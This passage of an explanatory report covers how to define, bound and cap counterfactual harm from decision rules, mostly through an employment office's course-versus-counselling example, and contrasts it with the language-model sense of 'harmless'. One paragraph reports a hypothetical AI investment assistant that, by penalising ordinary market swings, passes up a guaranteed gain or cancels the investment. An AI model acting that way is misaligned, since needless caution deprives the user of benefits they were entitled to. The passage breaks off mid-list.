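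Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Immerman asks whether an act leaves a person worse off than doing nothing to them would. *The worse than nothing account of harm* (2025) criticises this proposal. An employment office would still have to decide whether "nothing" means ordinary counselling or no service at all. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* compares an act with the alternatives relevant to the situation, but someone still has to identify those alternatives.

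*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* raises the deeper objection that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. Whether Mara would have found work with counselling might have depended on which application a recruiter happened to open first. If so, there may be no fact about what would have happened to her for the office to know. The office could still compare her chances of finding work under each decision. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson argues that the account also conflicts with the practical and moral importance of harm.

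Bradley concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved concepts. A contract can largely do this by stating an outcome and a baseline to compare it with, whatever "harm" means elsewhere.

### Measuring the loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the philosophers' account into a formula. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, which is their term for the baseline:

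*h = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))*

*a* is the decision, *ā* is the default action, *x* is what the office knows about the person and *y* is the person's actual outcome. *U* is the value of an outcome to that person. The sum runs over every outcome *y′* the person might have had under the default, weighted by its probability. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a gain in one possible case can't cancel a loss in another.

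If having a job is worth 1 and being without one is worth 0, the formula gives Mara an expected harm of ⅔ in the mix with harm and 0 in the mix without it. Anyone who has a job has an expected harm of 0 in both. In the mix with harm, the average over the cell is 75 × ⅔ ÷ 250 = 20%, which is the harm rate.

Richens and colleagues score each option by its expected value minus *λ* times its expected harm, where *λ* measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. In the mix with harm, the course scores 175 − 50*λ* in Mara's cell and counselling scores 150. If *λ* is above 0.5, the office keeps the whole cell in counselling and gives up 25 jobs to avoid harming 50 people.

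Aversion to harm differs from ordinary caution. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, which could easily be $100 higher or lower. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never takes the guaranteed $10, and with a high enough penalty it cancels the investment, because it penalises the market's ordinary swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, takes the $10 once its penalty is high enough.

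A seemingly simpler method, giving a fixed penalty to decisions known to be harmful, can steer people towards harm when conditions change. Suppose two courses each get 70% of people into work, but the classroom course harms 20% of them and the workshop harms nobody. Deducting a point from the classroom course steers people to the workshop. If conditions change so that the workshop does the harm, but both courses still get 70% of people into work, the same deduction steers people to the harmful course. Retraining the software on new records doesn't help, because they look the same as the old ones.

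Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under some change in conditions, any fixed score that depends only on what is on file, the decision and the observed outcome will give a top score to a needlessly harmful decision. A decision is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less expected harm. The theorem assumes that there are at least two options besides the default, and that people care about outcomes as well as the decision itself. A score that subtracts expected harm never has this fault, but calculating expected harm requires knowing how people would fare under both decisions. The theorem therefore gives the office a reason to distrust substitutes for harm, but not the information needed to replace them.

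The researchers also applied their method to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model based on randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* at 100 and no drug as the default, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average benefit. This is an attractive trade if the estimate of harm is right, but the estimate relies on the model's assumption that the same random factors affect a patient at every dose, which the trial averages can't confirm.

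### Adding causes and a default level

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. For them, an action harms a person if the person ends up below that level and taking the action instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They use Halpern's definition of causation, which lets us change the action while holding some other facts fixed.

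This solves the problem of the two agencies. The second agency did not in fact cancel the claim, so we keep that fixed and remove the first agency's cancellation. The woman would then still have her benefit, so the first agency caused her loss.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring the first agency's effect on the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this method gives no general rule for deciding which effects to ignore. Two examples from Richens and colleagues show how strongly the verdict depends on that decision. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops another thief from stealing $2. In the other, a woman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal structure is the same, but Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft and count the prevented torture. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but they don't follow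 from the formula alone.

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the size of a harm as:

*harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)*

Here *d* is the default level, *u′* is the value of the better outcome and *u* is the value of the actual one. If several alternatives would have been better, the harm is the largest result. Suppose a diner owes $100 for a meal in a place where a 20% tip is normal, but has only $5 left for the tip. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4 rather than $19, because she could not have left $20.

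The two definitions give different figures for an example from Richens and colleagues. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment, and doctors can choose between two treatments.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
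| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 makes no one worse off than they would have been untreated. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of these would have died of the disease anyway, so it makes 10% of patients worse off.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default level and compare each treatment with every alternative, assuming the effects are independent. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so 16% of patients count as harmed. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients before the disease can, so all of those patients count as harmed.

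Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so does better than one who uses treatment 2. This objection is strong against a rule that only minimises harm, but weaker against Richens and colleagues' own rule, which also counts survival. Under their rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ* and no treatment scores 0.5, so treating nobody is preferred only if *λ* is above 3.

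Another dispute is about a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm according to the formula, which Beckers and colleagues consider clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that we can choose no treatment instead. This answers the objection, but an office could exploit the same freedom by choosing its own decision rule as the default, so that following the rule would never count as harm.

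Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, we may hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so the simpler comparison seems right here.

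The simpler comparison will usually be enough for a single office choosing between a course and counselling. But when several agencies can affect the same person, a drafter needs an explicit rule about causes, because each agency could otherwise blame another.

### Average harm

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative that doesn't depend on anyone's unseen outcome. They call it interventionist harm, and it is the average harm of a decision for people with the same relevant characteristics. The course does average harm to people with characteristics *x* if:

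*E[U with the course | x] < E[U with counselling | x]*

*E* stands for the expected value. A randomised trial can estimate both sides. In the training example, the course raises employment in every cell, so it does no average harm in any of them.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to how medicine works. Medical ethics requires doctors to take due care and not impose undue risks. If trials show that two treatments have equally good results on average, a doctor can meet that standard with either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They also point out that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. The equivalent in Mara's cell is the 25 jobs lost when *λ* is above 0.5.

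What counts as harm under this definition depends heavily on what the office knows. Suppose 100 of the 250 people in Mara's cell already have a job interview. Of these, 90 would be in work with counselling and 70 with the course. Among the other 150, the figures are 60 and 105. The totals are still 150 and 175, but the course harms the people with interviews on average. An office that never asks about interviews would not find this out, so the drafter should list the questions the office has to ask. One useful question is what the jobseeker would choose, because, as Sarvet and Stensrud explain, people's intentions can provide information that is missing from the file.

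In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that supporters of the two approaches will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. They can still disagree about Mara's cell, where the course helps on average but may leave 50 people without a job they would otherwise have had. Someone who objects to that trade-off won't find average harm an adequate replacement for counterfactual harm.

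### How the baseline decides the verdict

Both kinds of harm require a baseline, and changing the baseline can change whether a decision counts as harmful, even when everyone's outcomes stay the same. The table shows how many of the 250 people in A-long-term each decision harms. It gives a range where the cell's employment figures don't determine an exact number.

| Decision | Compared with ordinary counselling | Compared with a rule that already gave the course |
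|---|---|---|
| Withhold the course | Nobody | 75 to 125 people |
| Give the course | 0 to 50 people | Nobody |

People who don't get the course get counselling, so withholding the course harms nobody if the baseline is counselling. If the baseline is instead the course, because the office already gave it to everyone in this cell, withholding it harms each person who would have had a job only with the course. An office that levels down by withdrawing the course therefore harms at least 75 people by this second baseline.

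Using the present rule as the baseline protects people who have planned around it. But it also protects those who benefit from an unfair rule, and it discourages experiments. An office that offers the course for a year and then stops would count as harming people, while an office that never offered it would not, even if both now provide the same counselling. A contract can reduce this problem by stating that a pilot doesn't change the baseline.

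The best option for each person is too demanding a baseline when places are scarce. If the office gives all 250 places to A-long-term, at least 100 unemployed people in the other three cells would have had a job if they had taken the course. Counting them all as harmed would mean the office broke the rule by running out of places. The baseline should therefore be something the office could have provided to everyone it covers.

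Ordinary counselling meets that condition, which makes it a sensible baseline for judging a new course. The drafter should specify the counselling as it stood on a particular date. Otherwise, the office could make the course look harmless by cutting back the counselling. People with a legal right to the course need a separate rule, because every refusal would count as harmless under this baseline.

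### Counting people or adding up losses

When the only outcomes are a job or no job, every loss is the same size. With more than two outcomes, losses can differ in size, so counting the people harmed can mislead. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, rank six outcomes for a tuberculosis patient, from death to a full cure without side effects. A count treats a patient who is cured with nausea instead of without it the same as a patient who dies instead of being cured.

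Adding up losses accounts for their size, but it allows many small losses to outweigh a terrible one. Beckers and colleagues discuss the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who claims that most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. Yet people risk a fatal crash when they drive to the shop for headache pills. If five million people each take a one in a million risk, about five of them will die.

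Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat the familiar risk of driving as if it were zero. Their formula can reflect this by replacing each probability with a weight before adding the harms. Such weights may describe how people feel about risk, but they are a poor reason for an office to ignore a small risk it imposes on thousands of people. The office can calculate the expected number of victims even if no single jobseeker would worry about the risk.

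The total also doesn't show how harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty if the average harm in a group named in advance exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. Suppose everyone takes the course and it leaves 50 people without a job they would otherwise have had, all of them in Mara's cell. The harm rate is 5% overall and 20% in the cell, so the penalty would apply if the allowed gap were 10 points.

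For example, this clause makes all four choices and is clear enough for two people to agree on what it means: "The course harms a participant if they are out of work six months after it starts and would have been in work with the counselling offered on 1 January 2027. Each such person counts once, and the limit applies separately in every cell."

### What "harmless" means for a language model

Developers of language models use "harmless" in another sense, which could confuse an office that buys a model to advise jobseekers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their sense, a harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

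Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made harmlessness a training target in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two replies, largely using their own idea of harm. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its scores guided the assistant's training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the workers' judgements about harm with those of a language model that applied written principles.

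Developers' more recent documents are more detailed. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how much difference its help would make if the information is freely available. The baseline for that last question is what the user could do without Claude. Anthropic also treats an unhelpful answer as having downsides. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also restricts what they may produce or help with.

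These standards are useful for a chatbot that might insult a client or explain how to make a weapon. But a rater, or a model applying principles, judges a response without seeing what later happens to the person who receives it. A polite and accurate letter offering Mara a place on the course would pass easily, even if she then lost a job because of the course. The drafter can therefore learn very little from a high harmlessness score about whether a decision rule leaves people worse off.

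The office also cannot tell from a system's behaviour alone how much harm the system predicts it will cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems guided by an internal model of the world. Different internal models can produce the same behaviour while predicting different amounts of harm.

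## Estimating how many people a system harms

Even when a contract defines harm precisely, the office may be unable to count the people harmed. The employment figures still limit how many there can be, sometimes tightly enough to show whether a decision rule stays within a harm cap, which is a maximum harm rate set in advance.

### The smallest and largest possible number

Let *p₀* be the share of people in work without the course and *p₁* the share in work with it. Anyone the course harms would be in work without it, so the harm rate can't be higher than *p₀*. The same person would be out of work with it, so the rate can't be higher than *1 − p₁* either. The minimum is the drop in employment, if there is one, and otherwise zero. Together:

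*max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)*

In Mara's cell, 60% of the 250 people would be in work without the course and 30% would be out of work with it. These figures are consistent with the course harming anywhere from 0 to 75 people. If it harms 75, it also helps 100, and the other 75 would be in work either way.

| Cell | In work without the course | Out of work with the course | Most the course could harm |
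|---|---|---|---|
| A-recent | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| A-long-term | 50 | 125 | 50 |
| B-recent | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| B-long-term | 25 | 175 | 25 |
| Sum of the four cells | 350 | 475 | 250 |

The totals alone allow for up to 350 people harmed, since 350 would be in work without the course and 475 would be out of work with it. The cells lower that maximum by 100. For example, 150 people in A-recent would be in work without the course, but only 75 would be out of work with it, so at least 75 of the 150 would be in work either way.

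If everyone takes the course, the harm rate is between 0% and 25%. An auditor could confirm that the office meets a cap of 30%, but couldn't tell whether it meets a cap of 5%. The contract therefore has to state what happens when the cap falls within the range. If the office fails only when an auditor can prove excessive harm, any course with a positive average effect in every cell will pass. If the office has to prove that harm is below the cap, it may have to withhold a course that harms nobody.

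### More detailed records

In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 people in Mara's cell who already have a job interview would be in work with counselling, but only 70 with the course. The course must therefore harm at least 20 of them. This narrows the range for the cell from 0–75 to 20–75, although the office has learned nothing new about anyone's unseen outcome.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus 2022) proves that calculating the limits for each kind of person and adding them up gives the narrowest range for the number of people harmed that the records allow without further assumptions. The range shrinks to a single number only if the records are enough to predict with certainty, for almost everyone, what will happen under at least one of the two decisions, and no employment office has records that good.

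Kallus applied the method to an experiment that gave unemployed people in France standard services, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded whether they found a job within six months. Switching people from private to public counselling raised employment slightly on average, so an official might have made the switch to save money. The minimum harm was zero without background information but above zero with it, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have had. The same was true of moving people from standard services to either kind of counselling.

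The result doesn't identify these people. The minimum comes entirely from groups with a negative average effect, so Kallus suggests looking at those groups first.

Splitting people into small groups can also produce false evidence of harm. If the course had no effect in any of 100 groups, chance would make it look harmful in about half of them, and an analyst who added up only those losses would overstate the minimum harm. Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to decide which groups to count and another to measure the effects. In a randomised trial, mistakes in choosing the groups can then make the range wider than necessary, but they don't systematically overstate the minimum.

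### Assumptions about the two outcomes

An office can narrow the range further if it assumes that the two potential outcomes aren't negatively correlated among people with the same characteristics. For example, people with good skills may be more likely to find work both with and without the course. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that under this assumption the harm rate is at most *p₀(1 − p₁)*. In Mara's cell that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, or 45 people instead of 75. Over all four cells, the maximum falls from 250 people to about 138.

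Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, use a formula that gives the harm rate for any possible correlation *ρ*:

*harm rate = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁))*

For Mara's cell, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the two outcomes | People harmed in Mara's cell |
|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 75 |
| −0.09 | 50 |
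| 0 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 39 |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 0 |

The mix with harm, in which 50 people miss out on a job because of the course, needs a correlation of only −0.09. An office that assumes the correlation isn't negative therefore rules out this mix, even though its records are consistent with it. Lock-in could easily produce a slightly negative correlation, because it most harms people who would have found work soon anyway. The assumption is more convincing in medicine, where healthier patients tend to do better under any treatment.

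Wu and colleagues suggest asking experts for a plausible lower limit on the correlation. In their simulations, when they assumed a correlation of at least 0.10 but the true correlation was zero, the harm rate ended up slightly above the cap. An office should therefore report its estimate for several correlations, including a negative one.

Some assumptions of this kind are partly testable. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018) assume, roughly, that people who would do better under one option also tend to do better under the other. They show how to check the assumption's implications against the data, which can refute the assumption but not prove it. They applied their method to the Knowledge Is Power Program, a network of American charter schools, and found that a substantial majority of students gained in maths.

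### What people choose for themselves

Records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the range without assuming anything about correlation. Mueller and Pearl (2022) illustrate this in *Personalized Decision Making* with an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, the drug raises survival by about 28 percentage points for both women and men. A later survey follows 2,000 women and 2,000 men who decided for themselves whether to take it.

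| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| *Trial* | | |
| Survive with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Survive without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| *Survey* | | |
| Took the drug and survived | 18.9% | 49% |
| Took the drug and died | 51.1% | 21% |
| Avoided the drug and survived | 21% | 21% |
| Avoided the drug and died | 9% | 9% |
| All survivors | 39.9% | 70% |

When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if they all took the drug. So at least 21% of men survive when they choose but would die if everyone took it. These men must have avoided the drug, because making everyone take it changes nothing for a man who chose it anyway. The drug would therefore kill at least 21% of men. It can't kill more, because only 21% would survive without it. The drug harms exactly 21% of men and saves 49%.

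A woman whom the drug would save survives if she takes it and dies if she doesn't. In the survey, she must be among the 18.9% of women who took it and survived or the 9% who avoided it and died, so the drug saves at most 27.9% of women. The average gain in women's survival in the trial is also 27.9 percentage points. That gain equals the share saved minus the share killed, so the drug kills no women.

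The trial alone did not reveal this difference. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, while men face a dilemma. If doctors could identify the men the drug would kill and treat only the others, 70% of men would survive.

The example also illustrates a quick test for harm. If a treatment harms nobody, the survival rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take it must lie between the two rates in the trial. The men's 70% falls outside that range, which proves that the treatment harms some men. The women's 39.9% falls within it, but that alone doesn't prove that the treatment harms no women.

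The figures in the example are unusually convenient because they imply that every man who took the drug would have died without it, and that every man who avoided it would have died with it. Real patients don't choose this well, so surveys will usually narrow the range rather than give an exact number. The method also requires the trial and the survey to cover the same population, and the drug to work equally well whether people choose it or are randomly assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that trials often select unusually healthy people and that taking part can change how patients respond. In a follow-up note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) add that medical trials often report only the difference between the two survival rates, but the method needs both rates.

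*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) rejects the whole approach as "dangerously misguided" and defends ordinary statistical decision theory. The men's figures lend this some support, because comparing averages is enough to identify the best of three policies without knowing the harm rate. Letting men choose saves 70% of them, making them all take the drug saves 49%, and banning it saves 21%.

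An employment office could get this kind of evidence by dividing people from the same population at random into three groups. One group takes the course, one gets counselling and one chooses between them. Suppose 80% of the choosers in Mara's cell were in work after six months, compared with 70% on the course and 60% in counselling. The course would then harm at least 10% of the cell, or 25 people, and the office would have a good reason to let everyone there choose.

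### The best rule under a harm cap

Once the office has a maximum for each cell, it can look for the decision rule that puts the most people in work without risking more harm than the cap allows. Li and colleagues propose this no-harm criterion. They compare a treatment that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. The first has the better average effect, 20 percentage points against 15, but only the second is acceptable under a strict cap. Despite its name, the criterion permits some harm, and Li and colleagues leave open how much a decision-maker should allow.

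Suppose the course in the training example may harm at most 75 of the 1,000 jobseekers and has places for everyone. Enrolling each cell uses up part of that limit, so the office should start with the cells where the course produces the most jobs for each person it might harm.

| Cell | Extra jobs | Most the course could harm | Extra jobs per person possibly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-long-term | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |
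| A-long-term | 75 | 50 | 1.50 |
| A-recent | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |
| B-recent | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |

The two long-term cells use the whole allowance of 75 and gain 125 of the 175 jobs that the course could produce if everyone took it. The office gives up the other 50 to guard against harm that may not exist. If the mix without harm is the true one for Mara's cell, the office gives up 25 of those jobs there without preventing any harm.

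Ranking cells by average gain alone can waste the allowance. With a cap of 50, an office that started with A-long-term would use the whole allowance there and gain 75 jobs. If it served B-long-term first and then half of A-long-term, chosen by lot, it would gain about 88 jobs with the same maximum harm.

A separate cap for each cell reduces the number of jobs gained much more. If the course may harm at most 5% of the people in any cell, the office can offer it to half of B-long-term, a quarter of A-long-term, a sixth of A-recent and an eighth of B-recent. The course again harms at most 50 people, but the office gains only about 51 jobs. The drafter may still prefer separate caps, because an overall cap allows all the harm to fall on one cell.

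The result also depends on what the office assumes about correlation. If it rules out negative correlations, the two long-term cells use up only about 43 of the 75. The office can then offer the course to about 180 people in A-recent too, which brings the total to 143 extra jobs. Mara might be one of those people, and the office would be putting them at risk based on an assumption it can't confirm.

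Wu and colleagues prove that the best rule treats a group only if its average gain is more than a certain multiple of its harm rate. Lowering the cap raises the multiple. A harm cap therefore leads to the same decisions as a suitable asymmetric utility, which counts harming someone more than helping them.

### What harm caps do to results

Nobody can check a harm cap against real outcomes, so Li and colleagues tested theirs on simulated ones. They took the characteristics of 2,570 people from a study of job training and invented two outcomes for each person. Treating everyone would harm 252 people, and the cap was set at 50. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

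| Rule | Additional good outcomes | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 584 | 114 |
| Cap, assuming no negative correlation | 237 | 43 |
| Cap, assuming the worst case | 114 | 17 |

Both capped rules kept harm below 50, but they gave up more than half of the benefit. The worst-case rule was much more cautious than necessary. Li and colleagues set each person's chances and then drew the two outcomes separately, which suits the rule that assumes no negative correlation. If the outcomes had been negatively correlated, that rule could have let harm exceed the cap.

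Wu and colleagues applied their method to real hospital records on right heart catheterisation, which means threading a thin tube into the heart to monitor it. A 1996 study raised concerns that the procedure might harm critically ill patients. Of the 5,735 patients in the records, 2,184 (38%) had the procedure within a day of admission. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days.

The doctors' actual decisions had an estimated harm rate of 5.5% to 7.9%, depending on the assumed correlation. A rule that maximised survival would have used the procedure on 75% of patients and harmed well over 5%. With worst-case harm capped at 5%, the rule treated about as many patients as the doctors had but chose different ones, with higher estimated survival and less estimated harm. Lowering the cap to 2% sharply reduced the number treated.

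This makes a cap look attractive, since doctors could apparently do better without treating more people. However, the patients weren't assigned to treatment at random, and the survival figures for each rule come from the researchers' statistical model. The comparison could be wrong if doctors responded to something outside the 50 recorded characteristics.

Many offices have more than two options and already use some of them. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) study how to change an existing policy while keeping harm within a set limit. As in the table for the training example, they divide each group's average gain by its worst-case harm and start with the group that has the highest ratio.

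In their numerical example, switching to the best treatment would raise one group's success rate from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%. The first group would gain 50 points and the second 40. But switching could harm up to 15% of the first group, the share who succeed on their current treatment, and only up to 5% of the second, the share who would fail on the new one. The ratio of gain to maximum harm is 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second group should switch first.

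Scauda and colleagues also prove that, when outcomes are yes or no, there is always an optimal plan in which everyone either keeps their present option or moves directly to the one with the best average result for their group. An office therefore never needs to move anyone to an option that is better than the present one but not the best, a result they call leapfrogging. They used their method to reanalyse I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that tests several treatments, and found that accounting for harm can change which combinations of treatment and patient group deserve lower priority in further testing.

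### A guarantee without a correct model

These rules respect the cap only if the estimated success rates are about right. The conformal policy learning of Jin and Egami works with any model, however poor, as long as it has data from a randomised trial and new people come from the same population. It treats "the course would harm this person" as a hypothesis, and offers the course only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. In outline:

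1. The office uses part of the trial to build a model that scores how safe the course looks for each person.
2. In the rest of the trial, it marks everyone whom the course might harm. Among people who got counselling, these are the ones who found work. Among people who took the course, they are the ones who didn't.
3. For each kind of person, it uses whichever half of the trial gives fewer false suspects. In Mara's cell that is the course half, where 30% are out of work, rather than the counselling half, where 60% are in work.
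4. When a new jobseeker arrives, it works out what share of the comparison cases are marked and look at least as safe as this person. It offers the course only if that share is below the harm cap.

With a bad model, many marked cases will look safe, so few new people will get the course. The office loses benefits but still stays within the cap. With a good model and enough data, the results approach the best possible for any rule that guarantees the cap in the worst case.

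In simulations by Jin and Egami, the method controlled the harm rate while still assigning treatment to many people. They report that it also tightly controlled the harm rate when they used it to decide who should receive an AI intervention designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

The guarantee holds on average over possible trials and new people, so harm in a particular intake can exceed the cap. The cap is also a share of everyone the office considers, not only of those who get the course. If 1,000 people apply and 100 get places, a cap of 5% allows the course to harm 50 people, half of the participants. To protect participants, a drafter should set the cap as a share of participants. Jin and Egami point out that an office could meet a 5% cap by offering the course to a random 5% of applicants, which would protect people but do them little good.

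### Repeated decisions

An office often makes several decisions about the same person, such as assigning a course in spring and a work placement in autumn. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) illustrate a trade-off between total outcome and harm with four invented patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of these operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

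The researchers find such plans by estimating the harm rate of each past decision, subtracting a penalty for it from the recorded outcome, and running an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted records. They also applied this method to records of HIV treatment. The estimates depend on an assumed correlation between the two outcomes, which the researchers advise users to vary.

The method measures harm separately at each stage, so it can penalise a temporary loss, such as lock-in, that a person later makes up. An office that cares about the whole year should define the outcome over that period.

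### Harm from advice

Software that only advises can also do harm, by leading a competent person away from the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study aids that cut a list of options to a shortlist and require the expert to choose from it. Such an aid does harm when an expert who would have been right without the shortlist gets the answer wrong with it.

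This harm can be estimated before anyone uses the aid. Suppose caseworkers choose among five possible diagnoses of why a client can't find work, and a panel later establishes the right one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, unaided caseworkers are right 700 times. The shortlist would have left out the right answer in 40 of those 700 files, so the aid would do harm in at least 4% of all files.

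The harm rate is exactly 4% if shortening the list never makes a caseworker miss an answer that is still on it. This is plausible but impossible to verify, because nobody can make the same decision afresh both with and without the shortlist. An experiment can check the weaker assumption that a shorter list containing the right answer doesn't lower the average success rate. Under that assumption, the maximum also includes the files in which the caseworker was wrong when working alone and the shortlist contains the right answer. If there are 250 of these, the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

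Straitouri and colleagues let the user set a limit on harm, then find how long the shortlists must be to stay within it. Using human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. The method suits tasks such as diagnosis, where someone eventually learns the right answer. It is much less suitable for deciding who should take a course, because nobody learns whether the course was the right choice for a given person.

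*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the first year of the randomised trial behind the 1,891 Dane County cases. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment as advice to a judge. The assessment scores the risk that people under arrest will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The judge saw the scores only in even-numbered cases.

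| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, without paying | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what people did afterwards. They found tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. They also found that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered very harmful.

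The scores could have harmed many people even though their overall effect was small. Suppose the scores harm anyone who faces cash bail that the judge would not have demanded without them. By the formula for the maximum, this could have happened to as many as 25.6% of people, the share who faced cash bail when the judge saw the scores. In that case, almost as many others would have avoided cash bail because of the scores, leaving the total nearly unchanged.

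Such an extreme result is unlikely, and a court can check for it more directly than an employment office can check for lost jobs. The court could have judges record a provisional decision before they see the scores and a final one afterwards. It would then have both decisions for the same person, although recording the first might make judges less willing to change their minds.

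## Whether a no-harm rule gives consistent decisions

Under a harm cap, the office faces no penalty for harm below the limit and may not exceed the limit, whatever the gain. An asymmetric utility is more gradual, scoring decisions so that harming one person counts for more than helping another to the same degree. Several statisticians think that such scores lead to absurd or contradictory decisions, and a drafter needs to know whether their objections apply to a contract that uses one fixed baseline.

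### Counting harm double

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, begin with an old question in ethics: is killing someone worse than letting them die? In their scoring, treating a person whom the treatment helps earns *g* points, and treating a person whom it harms loses *l* points. Treating anyone else changes nothing except for the cost of treatment, *c*, which is the same for everybody. Compared with leaving a group untreated, treating it scores on average:

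*g × average effect − (l − g) × harm rate − c*

If *g* and *l* are equal, the harm rate cancels out, and the office needs only the average effect. If instead helping someone earns one point, harming someone loses two, and the course is free, the score per person is the average effect minus the harm rate.

| Cell | Average effect | Highest possible harm rate | Score if nobody is harmed | Score in the worst case |
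|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-long-term | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| B-long-term | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| A-recent | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| B-recent | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.30 |

The course is worth giving to both long-term cells whatever the harm rate. In the two recent cells, it is worth giving only if it harms fewer than 10% of people. No trial comparing the course with counselling can establish this without further information or assumptions.

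The office could plan for the worst case, but what counts as worst depends on what it compares its rule with. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider three comparisons, which give these results in the training example:

- **Giving nobody the course.** The worst possibility is that the course harms as many people as the figures allow, so the office gives it only to the long-term cells.
- **Giving everybody the course.** The worst possibility is now that the course harms nobody and the office withheld it for no reason, so all four cells get it.
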